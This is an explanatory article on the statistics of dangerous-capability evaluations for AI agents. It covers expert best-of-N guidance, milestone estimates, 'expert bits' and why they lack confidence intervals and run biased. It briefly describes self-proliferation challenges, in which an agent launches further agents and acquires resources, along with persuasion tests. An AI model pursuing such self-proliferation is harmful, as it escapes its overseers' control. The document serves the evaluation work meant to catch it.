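# Confidence intervals for capability scores from expert-assisted AI agent trials

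## What is an expert-assisted agent trial, and what number does it produce?

An expert-assisted agent trial is a test in which a human specialist helps an AI agent through a task it cannot finish alone, while someone records how much help it needed. The agent is a language model inside software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. The evaluator then converts the amount of help into a number, usually an estimate of the probability that the agent would finish the task without help.

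Expert-assisted agent trials are used to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains the purpose of this testing at Google DeepMind. A developer chooses tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability and checks whether a model is getting close to the level at which that ability could enable severe harm. If the model is well short of that level, the developer can argue that it does not yet need costly safeguards. Pass-or-fail scoring is poorly suited to this purpose because a model that narrowly fails gets the same zero as one that makes no progress. Shah and colleagues prefer evaluations that capture gradual improvement.

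### The end-to-end success rate

A run is one attempt by an agent at a whole task. The end-to-end success rate, p, is the probability that a run with no help succeeds. Every method below estimates p.

The obvious way to estimate an agent's chance of success on a task is to repeat the task N times and take the share of runs that succeed. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) models each run as an independent trial that succeeds with probability p. The share of successes then equals p on average, with variance p(1 − p)/N, so more runs make the estimate more precise. But an evaluator needs 1/p runs, on average, to see a single success, and one run of a realistic task can last hours.

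If an agent's true success rate is one in a thousand, the chance that all 100 runs in a trial fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the estimated rate is then zero. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is the square root of 0.001 × 0.999/100, or about 0.0032, roughly three times the true rate. Somewhat larger budgets have the same problem. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), evaluators gave the agent between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the chance that all 200 attempts fail is still 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

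Højmark and colleagues point out that even a small chance of success may be unacceptable if the task is dangerous enough. A low success rate can also rise quickly as the agent becomes more reliable, because one mistake can derail a long run. As another worked calculation, suppose that a task has 50 steps, that the agent must get every one right, and that errors are independent. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step finishes with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 95% reliability, the probability is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, which is about fifteen times as high.

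### Four methods, each a fallback for the one before

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) addresses the problem with four methods in a set order. The evaluator moves to the next method only when the current one has produced no estimate.

The evaluator first runs the agent on the whole task. If every run fails, the evaluator tests the agent on milestones, which are predefined subtasks that it must complete in a fixed order. For setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the milestones are to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Each milestone gets its own batch of attempts, and each attempt starts with the earlier subtasks already complete. DeepMind used human-written solutions to create those starting states, but an evaluator can also reuse the agent's own successful attempts at the earlier subtasks.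 The evaluator then multiplies the milestone success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

Two milestones are enough to show the gain. Suppose the agent passes each one time in 20, for an end-to-end rate of 1 in 400. Out of 100 end-to-end runs, about 95 stop at the first milestone and so provide no data on the second. The probability that all 100 fail is (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or 78%. If the agent instead attempts each milestone 100 times separately, the probability that it never passes a given milestone is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

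When the agent fails a milestone on every attempt, the evaluator has a human expert choose among several candidate messages from the model at each step. This method, called expert best-of-N, is the only one of the four in which a person intervenes while the agent is working.

If the guided run also fails, the evaluator takes a human-written solution and computes the probability that the model would have produced exactly that text, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The text includes the written reasoning and the commands, with the tools' real outputs filled in. This method produces a number even when every run fails. But the number is only a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the task, and often an extremely low one, because it counts a single solution in a single wording. For example, if a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model would write each with probability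 0.9, the probability of the whole solution is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The model would get that score even if it solved the task every time in its own words.

### How a guided run works

A step is one point in a run at which the software asks the model for its next message or action, and a completion is one candidate answer to that request. In an ordinary run the software takes one completion and carries on. In expert best-of-N, each step goes like this:

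1. The software samples N completions from the model and removes duplicates.
2. It sorts the rest by the probability that the model assigns to each whole text, with the most probable first.
3. The expert reads down the list, stops at the first completion that seems to make progress towards the goal, and notes its place, i.
4. The run continues from that completion, and the others play no further part.

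Højmark and colleagues tried the procedure on their own tasks, with 16 completions at each step and three guided runs per task. They counted a run as a success if a chosen completion submitted the right answer, and as a failure if it submitted a wrong answer or the run reached its message limit.

The expert looks for the first adequate completion, so a brilliant idea ranked ninth goes unused if a passable one is ranked second. The ranking reflects how likely the model is to write a text, not how good it is. Long messages tend to rank lower simply because the probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

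### From picks to bits to a probability

An expert who has to go further down the list supplies more information, and this information is measured in expert bits. Choosing the completion in place i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

Højmark and colleagues trace the formula to Claude Shannon's information theory. If an outcome has probability w, an efficient code needs −log₂ w bits to name it: one bit for the result of a fair coin flip, three bits for one outcome out of eight equally likely ones. DeepMind gives place i in the list a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), fixed before anyone has picked anything, and treats that weight as the probability. The cost in bits follows directly. Worked out for a few places, it looks like this:

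| Place of the chosen completion | Weight | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 6.78 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.09 |

Choosing even the top completion counts as one bit of expert help, although it doesn't change what the model would most probably have done.

The weights can be treated as probabilities because they add up to one over an infinite list. Each weight 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so the sum is (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) and so on. In the sum of the first N weights, everything cancels except the first and last terms, leaving 1 − 1/(N + 1), which approaches one as N grows. For a list of 16, the weights add up to 16/17, and the remaining 1/17 is the total weight of all places after the 16th.

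Many other sets of weights also add up to one, such as those made by halving at every place (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). Halving shrinks the weights much faster, giving the sixteenth place 1/65,536 instead of the 1/272 it gets under DeepMind's rule. Højmark and colleagues call DeepMind's choice reasonable because the weight falls with i and is spread out better than with halving, but nobody derived the rule from how often models produce useful completions.

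The bits add up over the steps of a run, and a total of b bits means an estimated success probability of 2⁻ᵇ. Multiplying the weights of all the picks gives the same estimate.

For example, an expert guides an agent through a task in four steps and picks the first completion, then the third, the first and the second.

- The costs are log₂(1 × 2) = 1.00, log₂(3 × 4) = 3.58, log₂(1 × 2) = 1.00 and log₂(2 × 3) = 2.58 bits, which sum to 8.17 after rounding.
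- The weights are 1/2, 1/12, 1/2 and 1/6, and their product is 1/288.
- The two agree, since log₂ 288 = 8.17. The estimated end-to-end success rate is 1/288, or about 0.35%.

If each place were drawn at random with the weights above, instead of picked by the expert, this exact sequence would come up once in 288 tries on average. An unaided agent does not work like this random draw, and Højmark and colleagues found that their agents succeeded more often than such scores implied. A failed guided run has no finite score because its estimated probability is zero, which no finite number of bits converts to.

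### Point estimates, intervals, coverage and bias

The figure 1/288 is a point estimate, a single-number estimate of an unknown quantity. It doesn't show how far the true value might be from the estimate. To take a simpler case, if an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 unaided runs, the point estimate of its end-to-end success rate is 20%, but an agent with a true rate of 10% or 40% could easily have produced the same result.

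A confidence interval is a range from a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repetitions, such as 95%. For 2 successes in 10, a standard exact method gives 2.5% to 55.6%. The worked calculation looks for the rates at which the result would just count as surprising:

- At a true rate of 55.6%, the chance of two successes or fewer is 0.444¹⁰ + 10 × 0.556 × 0.444⁹ + 45 × 0.556² × 0.444⁸, or 2.5%.
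- At a true rate of 2.52%, the chance of two successes or more is 1 − 0.9748¹⁰ − 10 × 0.0252 × 0.9748⁹, again 2.5%.

The method keeps every rate in between.

A credible interval starts from a prior belief about the success rate, updates it on the data, and covers a stated share of the resulting probability. If an evaluator first treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then observes two successes and eight failures, the updated belief is a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 2 + 1 = 3 and 8 + 1 = 9. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 6.0% to 51.8% (worked calculation). An evaluator who accepts the prior can then say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. A 95% confidence interval does not support that claim, because its 95% describes how the procedure performs over many repetitions, not the probability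 that one particular range contains the true rate.

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval procedure contains the true value, and it can differ from the advertised share. Suppose the true rate is 30% and many evaluators each make ten runs and apply the exact method. Each evaluator's interval includes 30% unless they see 7 or more successes, in which case it starts at 34.8% or higher. That happens in about 1.1% of batches, so coverage at this rate is about 98.9%. The exact method is cautious, but coverage can also fall below the advertised share. An interval with poor coverage is arguably worse than none, since readers will trust it.

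Bias is the gap between an estimator's average value and the true value, and more data does not remove it. If the agent with 2 successes in 10 has a true success rate of 20%, but half of its successes take a route that the grader does not recognise, the measured rate will average 10%. With 10,000 runs, the interval around 10% will be very narrow and will exclude the true rate of 20%. Højmark and colleagues class the share of successful end-to-end runs as unbiased and the expert best-of-N score as biased.

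### Expert bits in the Gemma 2 report

DeepMind has published expert bits as bare totals. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), the technical report on a family of openly available models, compared the family's largest model with two of DeepMind's Gemini models on ten self-proliferation challenges. Self-proliferation means that an agent starts up further agents on other machines and acquires the resources to keep them running. The easiest challenge was to install a Bitcoin wallet, and another was to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server.

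| Model | Challenges passed end-to-end | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert bits to solve all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |

The end-to-end column doesn't separate the three models, which is the situation the fallback methods are meant for. Milestones and expert bits rank the models in the same order, which is mildly reassuring about both measures.

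The totals are oddly large, though. With 16 completions per step, the number that Højmark and colleagues used, a single pick can add at most 8.09 bits. Reaching 12,462 bits through picks alone would therefore take at least 12,462/8.09, or about 1,540, picks, even if every one came from the very bottom of the list. Much of the total probably came from human-written solutions, where every token can add bits, but *Gemma 2* gives no breakdown. Read as a probability, 12,462 bits is 2⁻¹²⁴⁶², or about 10⁻³⁷⁵¹ (12,462 × 0.301 ≈ 3,751), which is too small for anyone to check.

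None of the three totals has a confidence interval. Gemma 2 27B needed 564 fewer bits (4%) than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and a reader cannot tell whether the difference reflects the models or would disappear if a different expert assisted on the same tasks.

The same team did attach intervals to two of its four tests of persuasion. In one, called Money Talks, participants received a £20 bonus and talked with a model that tried to get them to give part of it to charity. They pledged £3.72 ± £1.07 on average after talking with Gemma 2 27B, against £2.61 ± £0.70 with no chatbot. The ± figures are 95% bootstrap intervals. To calculate one, the analyst draws many new samples from the recorded results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages. With intervals this wide, the extra £1.11 could be due to chance, and the team reported no significant difference. In the other test, Web of Lies,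 human persuaders moved participants towards a wrong answer by 23% ± 14%, while Gemma 2 27B produced no measurable shift (1% ± 4%). These intervals supported the team's conclusion that the model was significantly weaker than people at this task.

A bootstrap needs repeated observations to resample. Web of Lies had 100 participants, and Google DeepMind used 24 unaided runs when it bootstrapped 95% intervals for Gemini 3 Pro's scores on machine-learning research tasks in 2025. For expert bits, *Gemma 2* gives one total per model and does not give the number of guided runs used to produce it.

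## Why does expert best-of-N give a single number without a confidence interval?

Højmark and colleagues criticize expert best-of-N for yielding a point estimate without a confidence interval. In their charts, each milestone estimate has a bar showing its 97.5% interval, but each expert best-of-N estimate is a dot with no bar, because a guided run does not produce the data needed to calculate an interval.

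### What an interval requires

To put an interval around an estimate, an analyst has to know how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the trial. The analyst can learn this by repeating the trial or by knowing the sampling distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result. The milestone method allows both. Højmark and colleagues ran 100 attempts at each milestone, and the number of passes in 100 independent attempts follows the binomial distribution, whose only unknown is the pass rate.

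A tiny sample does not by itself rule out a confidence interval. Suppose x is a single draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. According to Rodríguez's *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, the range x ± 5|x| covers the mean at least 90% of the time, so a reading of 3 gives −12 to 18. This works because when the spread is small compared with the mean, x lands close to the mean, and when the spread is large, x tends to be far from zero, which makes the range wide. Gerard's *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters* (2026) derives similar ranges for many symmetric distributions, including a 95% range of about −9.15x to 10.15x for the normal distribution. These ranges are very wide, but they are valid because the analyst knows the shape of the distribution that x came from.

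### Why a guided run falls short

Each step of a guided run yields one number, the place i of the completion that the expert chose. Each step also poses a different problem, so the 20 places from a 20-step run are not 20 measurements of the same thing. The agent may need to list the files in a folder at one step and work out why a program crashes at another. If the expert picks places 1, 1, 1 and 9, the fourth step was probably harder than the others, but nobody can tell whether a second try at it would give another 9 or a 2. Each pick also determines what the agent faces next.

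An evaluator can repeat the whole run, as Højmark and colleagues did three times per task. They left out failed runs, which have no finite score, so their average covers only the runs that worked.

The remaining option is the sampling distribution, but sorting the completions and removing duplicates obscure it. Suppose that at some step the model writes the same exact command 30% of the time, and that this command makes progress. The other 70% of its completions are useless, and no two of them are alike. The good command appears at least once among 16 completions with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7% (worked calculation). It is by far the most probable text, so it ranks first, and the expert picks it.

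Suppose the two groups are swapped, so that the common command is useless and the varied 70% all make progress. The useless command takes first place 99.7% of the time, and the expert almost always picks place 2. The model that does better at this step gets a weight of 1/6, and the one that does worse gets 1/2. The place therefore depends on both how often a model is right and how it spreads its probability over different wordings, and these two effects can't be separated using the score.

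### The weight is a code length

The weight 1/(i(i + 1)) doesn't provide the probabilities needed for a confidence interval, because it comes from a rule for encoding numbers. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, using a code does not mean assuming the data follow the matching probabilities, since "we may have no idea what distribution generates our data".

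Other codes are just as legitimate and give other scores. The tutorial's own simple code for whole numbers costs 2 log₂ i + 1 bits, which corresponds to a weight of 1/(2i²). Take the four-step run with picks at places 1, 3, 1 and 2, which scores 1/288 under DeepMind's rule. These worked calculations score it again:

- Under the tutorial's code, the score is 1/2 × 1/18 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/576.
- Under weights that halve at each place, it is 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/128.

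The agent and the picks are the same each time.

Coding theory also explains why a first-place pick takes a full bit. *Optimal Universal Coding of Integers* (Yan, Han and Zheng, 2026) studies codes designed knowing only that larger numbers are never more likely than smaller ones. It compares a code's average length with the source's entropy, which is the lower limit for any code, or with one bit if the entropy is lower. The best possible code is guaranteed to stay within a factor of about 2.0001 of that benchmark, and the first codeword of an optimal code must be one bit long. A factor of two is tolerable for storing data but not for estimating a probability, because doubling the bits squares the probability. Ten bits correspond to about 1 in 1,000, and 20 bits to about 1 in a million.

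Højmark and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. The analyst samples in a way that makes the event more common, then corrects each result by multiplying it by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. In a guided run, the expert alters the sampling. Suppose that 80% of completions at a step are acceptable and that the expert always finds one. Each acceptable completion is then 1/0.8 times as likely as before, so the right correction is 0.8, regardless of the completion's place among the samples (worked calculation), whereas DeepMind's weight can never exceed 0.5.

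They also describe a way to inflate the bit total at will. If an easy task, such as fixing a bug, also requires the agent to print "hello world" afterwards, the success rate hardly changes, but the total rises by at least one bit. With enough trivial steps like this, the easy task has the same total as a hard one, so no general formula can convert bits into success rates. The same formula would be needed to convert the two ends of an interval around the bit total.

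### One pick from an unsorted list

A simplified version of the procedure has a known sampling distribution. In this version, the expert reads the completions in the order the model produced them, including duplicates, and stops at the first acceptable one. In the simplest case, where the task has only one step, an unaided agent succeeds exactly when its one completion is acceptable, so p is both the acceptance probability and the end-to-end success rate.

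The expert stops at place i if the first i − 1 completions are unacceptable and the next one is acceptable. This happens with probability (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ × p, so i follows a geometric distribution. Statisticians call this way of collecting data inverse binomial sampling. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) traces the method to a 1945 paper by Haldane and examines what confidence level an estimate can guarantee for every value of p.

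A 95% interval follows from a single pick. Suppose the expert stops at place 4. As with 2 successes in 10 runs, the worked calculation looks for the values of p at which the result would just count as surprising:

- The expert stops at place 4 or earlier with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. This equals 2.5% when p = 1 − 0.975^(1/4), or 0.006.
- The expert stops at place 4 or later if the first three completions are all unacceptable, which has probability (1 − p)³. This equals 2.5% when p = 1 − 0.025^(1/3), or 0.71.

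The interval therefore runs from about 0.006 to 0.71. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Place of the pick | DeepMind's weight | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.025 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.013 to 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.006 to 0.708 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.336 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.218 |

Limiting the list to 16 completions doesn't change these figures, because a list with no acceptable completion counts as a place after the 16th.

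One pick barely narrows down p. DeepMind's weight falls inside the interval in every row, so it doesn't look wrong at a single step. The errors become serious when the evaluator multiplies the weights of many steps.

### The only unbiased estimate from one pick

An unbiased estimate of p would at least be right on average. In this model exactly one exists, and it is of little use.

Write q for 1 − p, and let T(i) be the value that an estimator assigns to a pick at place i. Its average is T(1)p + T(2)pq + T(3)pq² + …, which has to equal p whatever p is. Dividing by p gives

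T(1) + T(2)q + T(3)q² + … = 1 for every q between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is constant, so every term that contains q must have a coefficient of zero. That leaves T(1) = 1 and T(i) = 0 for every later place. The estimate is 100% if the first completion is acceptable and 0% otherwise.

This worked calculation agrees with a 1959 theorem by DeGroot, restated in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024). The theorem identifies which functions of p have an unbiased estimator under inverse binomial sampling and gives a formula for that estimator. For a single acceptable completion, the formula takes successive derivatives of (1 − q)/(1 − q) at q = 0. That expression equals 1, so every term after the first is zero.

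The unbiased estimate depends only on the first completion the expert reads, so it is no better than one unaided attempt. An expert who kept reading until a second acceptable completion would provide more information. Mendo gives the unbiased estimate (r − 1)/(n − 1) for r acceptable completions among n read, where the last one read is acceptable. If the second acceptable completion were the eighth one read, the estimate would be 1/7.

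Multiplying unbiased estimates over several steps makes the problem worse. If the estimates are independent, their product is still unbiased, but it can be zero in nearly every run. With ten steps and an acceptance probability of 0.5 at each, the product is 1 in one of every 1,024 runs on average and 0 in the rest. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) addresses this problem in fitting models of human and animal behaviour.

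They solve this by estimating the logarithm of p. The estimate is 0 for a pick at place 1 and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(i − 1)) for a pick at place i. It is unbiased for every p, and its variance never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A pick at place 4 gives −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = −1.83, which is 1.83/0.693 = 2.64 bits of help (worked calculation). DeepMind's rule gives 4.32 bits for the same pick. So a place in a list can yield a score with a known average and variance if the list is unsorted and the score comes from the distribution of the places.

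### The average of DeepMind's weight

In the same model, a worked calculation gives the average of 1/(i(i + 1)):

- The average is the sum over all places of pqⁱ⁻¹/(i(i + 1)).
- Since 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), this equals p/q times the difference between two sums, one of qⁱ/i and the other of qⁱ/(i + 1).
- The sum of qⁱ/i is −ln p, and the sum of qⁱ/(i + 1) is (−ln p − q)/q.
- Their difference is 1 + (p/q) ln p, so the average weight is p(q + p ln p)/q².

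| True acceptance probability p | Average weight | Average weight divided by p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.466 | 0.52 |
| close to 1 | close to 0.5 | close to 0.5 |

The weight is nearly unbiased at hard steps but too low by almost half at easy ones. Long tasks tend to contain many easy steps, and this bias roughly halves the score at each one.

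Leaving out failed runs can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If p is 0.01 and the list stops at 16, then 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, of attempts have no acceptable completion. The average weight over all attempts, counting failures as zero, is 0.0093. The average over only the 14.9% of attempts that succeed is 0.0093/0.149, or 0.062, about six times the true probability (worked calculation).

A different set of weights would not remove the bias, because naming the expert's pick takes more information than its log probability of success would suggest. If p is 0.5, the correct figure is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The best code for the pick then has weights that halve at each place, matching the actual probabilities. It uses i bits for place i, and the average place is 2, so it averages 2 bits, twice the correct figure. No code can have a lower average, by a standard result that the minimum description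 length tutorial calls the information inequality. DeepMind's rule does only slightly worse, with an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.58 + 0.125 × 3.58 + … = 2.20 bits (worked calculation).

More steps increase the bias faster than the random variation. van Opheusden and colleagues note that when an analyst adds up independent estimates, the bias grows in proportion to their number and the standard deviation only with its square root. At p = 0.5, DeepMind's rule adds 1.20 bits too many per step, with a standard deviation of 1.38 bits (worked calculation):

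| Steps | Correct total | Average total of expert bits | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 22.0 | 1.38 × √10 = 4.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 87.9 | 1.38 × √40 = 8.7 |

If an evaluator repeated the ten-step run many times and drew an interval of two standard deviations around the average total, the interval would span 13.2 to 30.8 bits and miss the correct total of 10. Averaging more runs would narrow the interval for the average but leave it centred on 22.

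### Ten first-place picks

Suppose an expert guides an agent through a ten-step task, picking the first completion at every step, and the agent finishes. The score is (1/2)¹⁰, or slightly under 0.1%.

In the simplified version, the first completion on the list is the one the software would have used in an ordinary run. The expert read ten completions, approved all of them and changed nothing, so the trial was one successful unaided run.

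One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate of 100%, so only the lower limit matters. If the true rate were below 5%, a single attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.05 (worked calculation). That limit is about 51 times the score (0.05 × 1,024 = 51.2). For a task with twenty steps and twenty first-place picks, the score would fall below one in a million, but the lower limit would still be 0.05.

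### What still holds when the list is sorted

DeepMind's procedure sorts the list and removes duplicates, which changes some of these results. Sorting doesn't change how the score is calculated. A first-place pick still counts as one bit, ten of them still give 1/1,024, and the steps still aren't repetitions of one another.

The geometric distribution would still apply if duplicates stayed in the list and a completion's rank were unrelated to whether it was acceptable. There is some evidence for the second condition. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that the probability a model assigns to a response often predicts correctness across different prompts, but is a poor indicator of correctness among responses to the same prompt. All 16 completions at a step answer the same prompt. But even if probability is a poor indicator on average, it can be a strong one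 at particular steps, as with the command that the model writes 30% of the time.

An interval that makes no assumption about the order is possible, but it is even wider. A pick at place 4 of a sorted list shows that at least one of the 16 completions was acceptable and at least three were not. If the 16 are independent and the expert applies one standard to all of them, the worked calculation is:

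- At p = 0.0016, the chance of at least one acceptable completion is 1 − 0.9984¹⁶, or 2.5%.
- At p = 0.96 (more exactly 0.9595), the chances of zero, one and two unacceptable completions are 0.516, 0.349 and 0.110. That leaves 2.5% for three or more.

The interval widens from 0.006–0.71 to 0.0016–0.96. An expert who judged all 16 completions could get a much narrower interval, but under the procedure the expert must stop at the first acceptable one.

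Neither the formula for the average weight nor the direction of the bias carries over. In the example where the model writes the good command 30% of the time, the expert almost always picks place 1, and the weight of 0.5 is too high. With ten such steps, about 97% of guided runs (0.997¹⁰) would have ten first-place picks and score 1/1,024. An unaided agent would finish with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000 (worked calculation). Højmark and colleagues found that scores on their own tasks were too low, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

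After ten first-place picks from a sorted list, the lower limit of 0.05 still holds, but it applies to an agent that samples 16 completions at each step and always uses the most probable one. The expert approved that completion every time, so the run counts as one unaided success for that agent. An ordinary agent samples a single completion and uses it. In the example, the agent that picks from 16 gets each step right 99.7% of the time and the ordinary agent 30% of the time, so a limit for one is weak evidence about the other.

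## How far are the scores from real success rates, and would an interval help?

On tasks with known success rates, expert best-of-N scores have been between about 4 times and more than 400 times too low. The evidence is a single 2024 experiment, in which Højmark and colleagues ran agents on ten tasks and compared the scores with the share of unaided runs that succeeded. An interval around a score that far off would mostly add precision to a wrong estimate.

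### Ten tasks with known success rates

The ten tasks were short puzzles that involved running commands, writing Python and solving logic or maths problems. The team adapted four of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, and this choice favours the milestone method. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 attempted four tasks, and one built on GPT-4o attempted the other six. Both models are now old, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with newer ones.

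For each task, the team made 100 end-to-end runs, in addition to the 100 attempts at each milestone and the three guided runs. An earlier account of the same experiment gives 10 completions per step in the guided runs instead of 16. The team graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. Strict grading required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. Outcome grading was based only on the final answer, which is usually all that matters outside a test.

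| Task | Model | Success rate, final answer only | Success rate, strict | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 (0.003) | 0.008 |
| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.176 (0.232) | 0.000 |
| Fibonacci square | GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.248 (0.328) | 0.017 |
| Debugging program | GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.364 (0.452) | 0.050 |
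| Secret Santa | GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.317 (0.398) | 0.017 |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.666 (0.753) | 0.138 |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.392 (0.477) | 0.004 |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.556 (0.649) | 0.002 |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.769 (0.844) | 0.055 |
| Double then double | GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.952 (0.966) | 0.004 |

Every expert best-of-N score is below the success rate for the final answer. The closest is agent script, with a score of 0.008 against a success rate of 0.03. Half of the scores are too low by a factor of more than 25, and the freon volume score is too low by a factor of about 450. The scores leave out failed guided runs, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the averages further.

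The expert scores don't put the tasks in the right order either. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The rank correlation with the final-answer success rates is 0.06 for the expert best-of-N scores and 0.95 for the milestone estimates (calculated from the table). So the milestone estimates are too low but still separate easy tasks from hard ones, which the expert scores in this experiment did not do.

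### Eight easy steps

The last row shows the problem most clearly. In "double then double", the agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles the last number and submits the result, through eight milestones. The GPT-3.5 agent succeeded in 96 of 100 runs, but the reported score was 0.004. If the expert picks the top completion at each of eight steps, the score is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or 0.0039, which matches the reported score and suggests that the expert never had to help.

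An agent that completes all eight equally hard steps of a task 96% of the time gets each step right with probability 0.96^(1/8), or about 99.5%. DeepMind's rule gives each step a weight of 50%, and multiplying eight of these weights gives 1/256, or about 0.4%. The agent's 96% success rate is about 246 times that figure (worked calculation).

The weight is least accurate for easy steps, and more capable models find more steps easy. A rerun with current models would therefore probably find larger errors on tasks of the same length.

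One fair objection to the experiment is that its tasks were too easy. DeepMind turns to guided runs only after every unaided run has failed and the agent has got stuck at a milestone, whereas nine of these ten agents succeeded at least a quarter of the time. Testing harder tasks would take many more runs. According to a formula in Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018), a set of lectures on simulation methods, measuring a rare probability ε with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/ε runs, or 100,000 runs for a success rate of one in a thousand.

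The weight is nearly unbiased at hard steps, at least in the simplified version with an unsorted list, but hard tasks also contain easy steps, so their scores can still be far too low. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the agent gets 18 of them right 99% of the time and the other two 5% of the time. The true success rate is 0.99¹⁸ × 0.05², or 0.21%. Even if the weights for the two hard steps are exactly right, first-place picks at the 18 easy steps multiply the score by 1/262,144 instead of 0.83. The score is then too low by a factor of about 220,000 (worked calculation).

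### The correct weight

Importance sampling also gives the correct weight for a whole guided run. Let p(x) be the probability that the unaided agent produces the run x, and q(x) the probability that the agent and the expert together produce it. Let f(x) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Owen gives the estimate from n runs as

(1/n) × [f(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)].

This estimate is unbiased because a run x occurs with probability q(x) and contributes f(x)p(x)/q(x). In the expected value, the q's cancel, leaving the sum of f(x)p(x) over all possible runs, which is the unaided success rate. This only requires q(x) to be above zero for every successful run the unaided agent could produce.

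A single-step task is enough to check this (worked calculation). Suppose two commands work, and the agent writes command A 30% of the time, command B 10% of the time, and something useless otherwise, so its true success rate is 0.4.

- If guidance leads to A in 70% of runs and to B in 30%, the weights are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. The average is 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.4, as it should be.
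- If the expert dislikes B and never picks it, every run ends with A and gets a weight of 0.3/1. The estimate is 0.3 after three runs and 0.3 after three thousand.
- Under DeepMind's rule, if A is always at the top of the list, the estimate is 0.5, again regardless of the number of runs.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point behind the second case, which is that more runs may not bring the estimate to the true value if the policy that collects the data never takes some action the audited agent would take. An expert with a firm idea of how a task should be done is such a policy.

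For a run with many steps, the correct weight is the product of the ratios at each step. DeepMind's rule also multiplies one factor per step, but it uses the wrong factor.

Evaluators can't calculate the correct ratio because they know only one of its two terms. They can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, but q depends on which completions the expert would have accepted in samples that nobody drew.

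Researchers who replace the expert with a second language model avoid this difficulty, because they can calculate both probabilities. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal parameters until a rare kind of output became common, then weighted each sampled text by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and adjusted models. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the tests where they could best verify the answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers. For most of the requests it tested, 1,000 samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 plain ones. In both studies, models wrote text without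 a human guide, so the results support using the weight p/q but don't show how to obtain q for a person.

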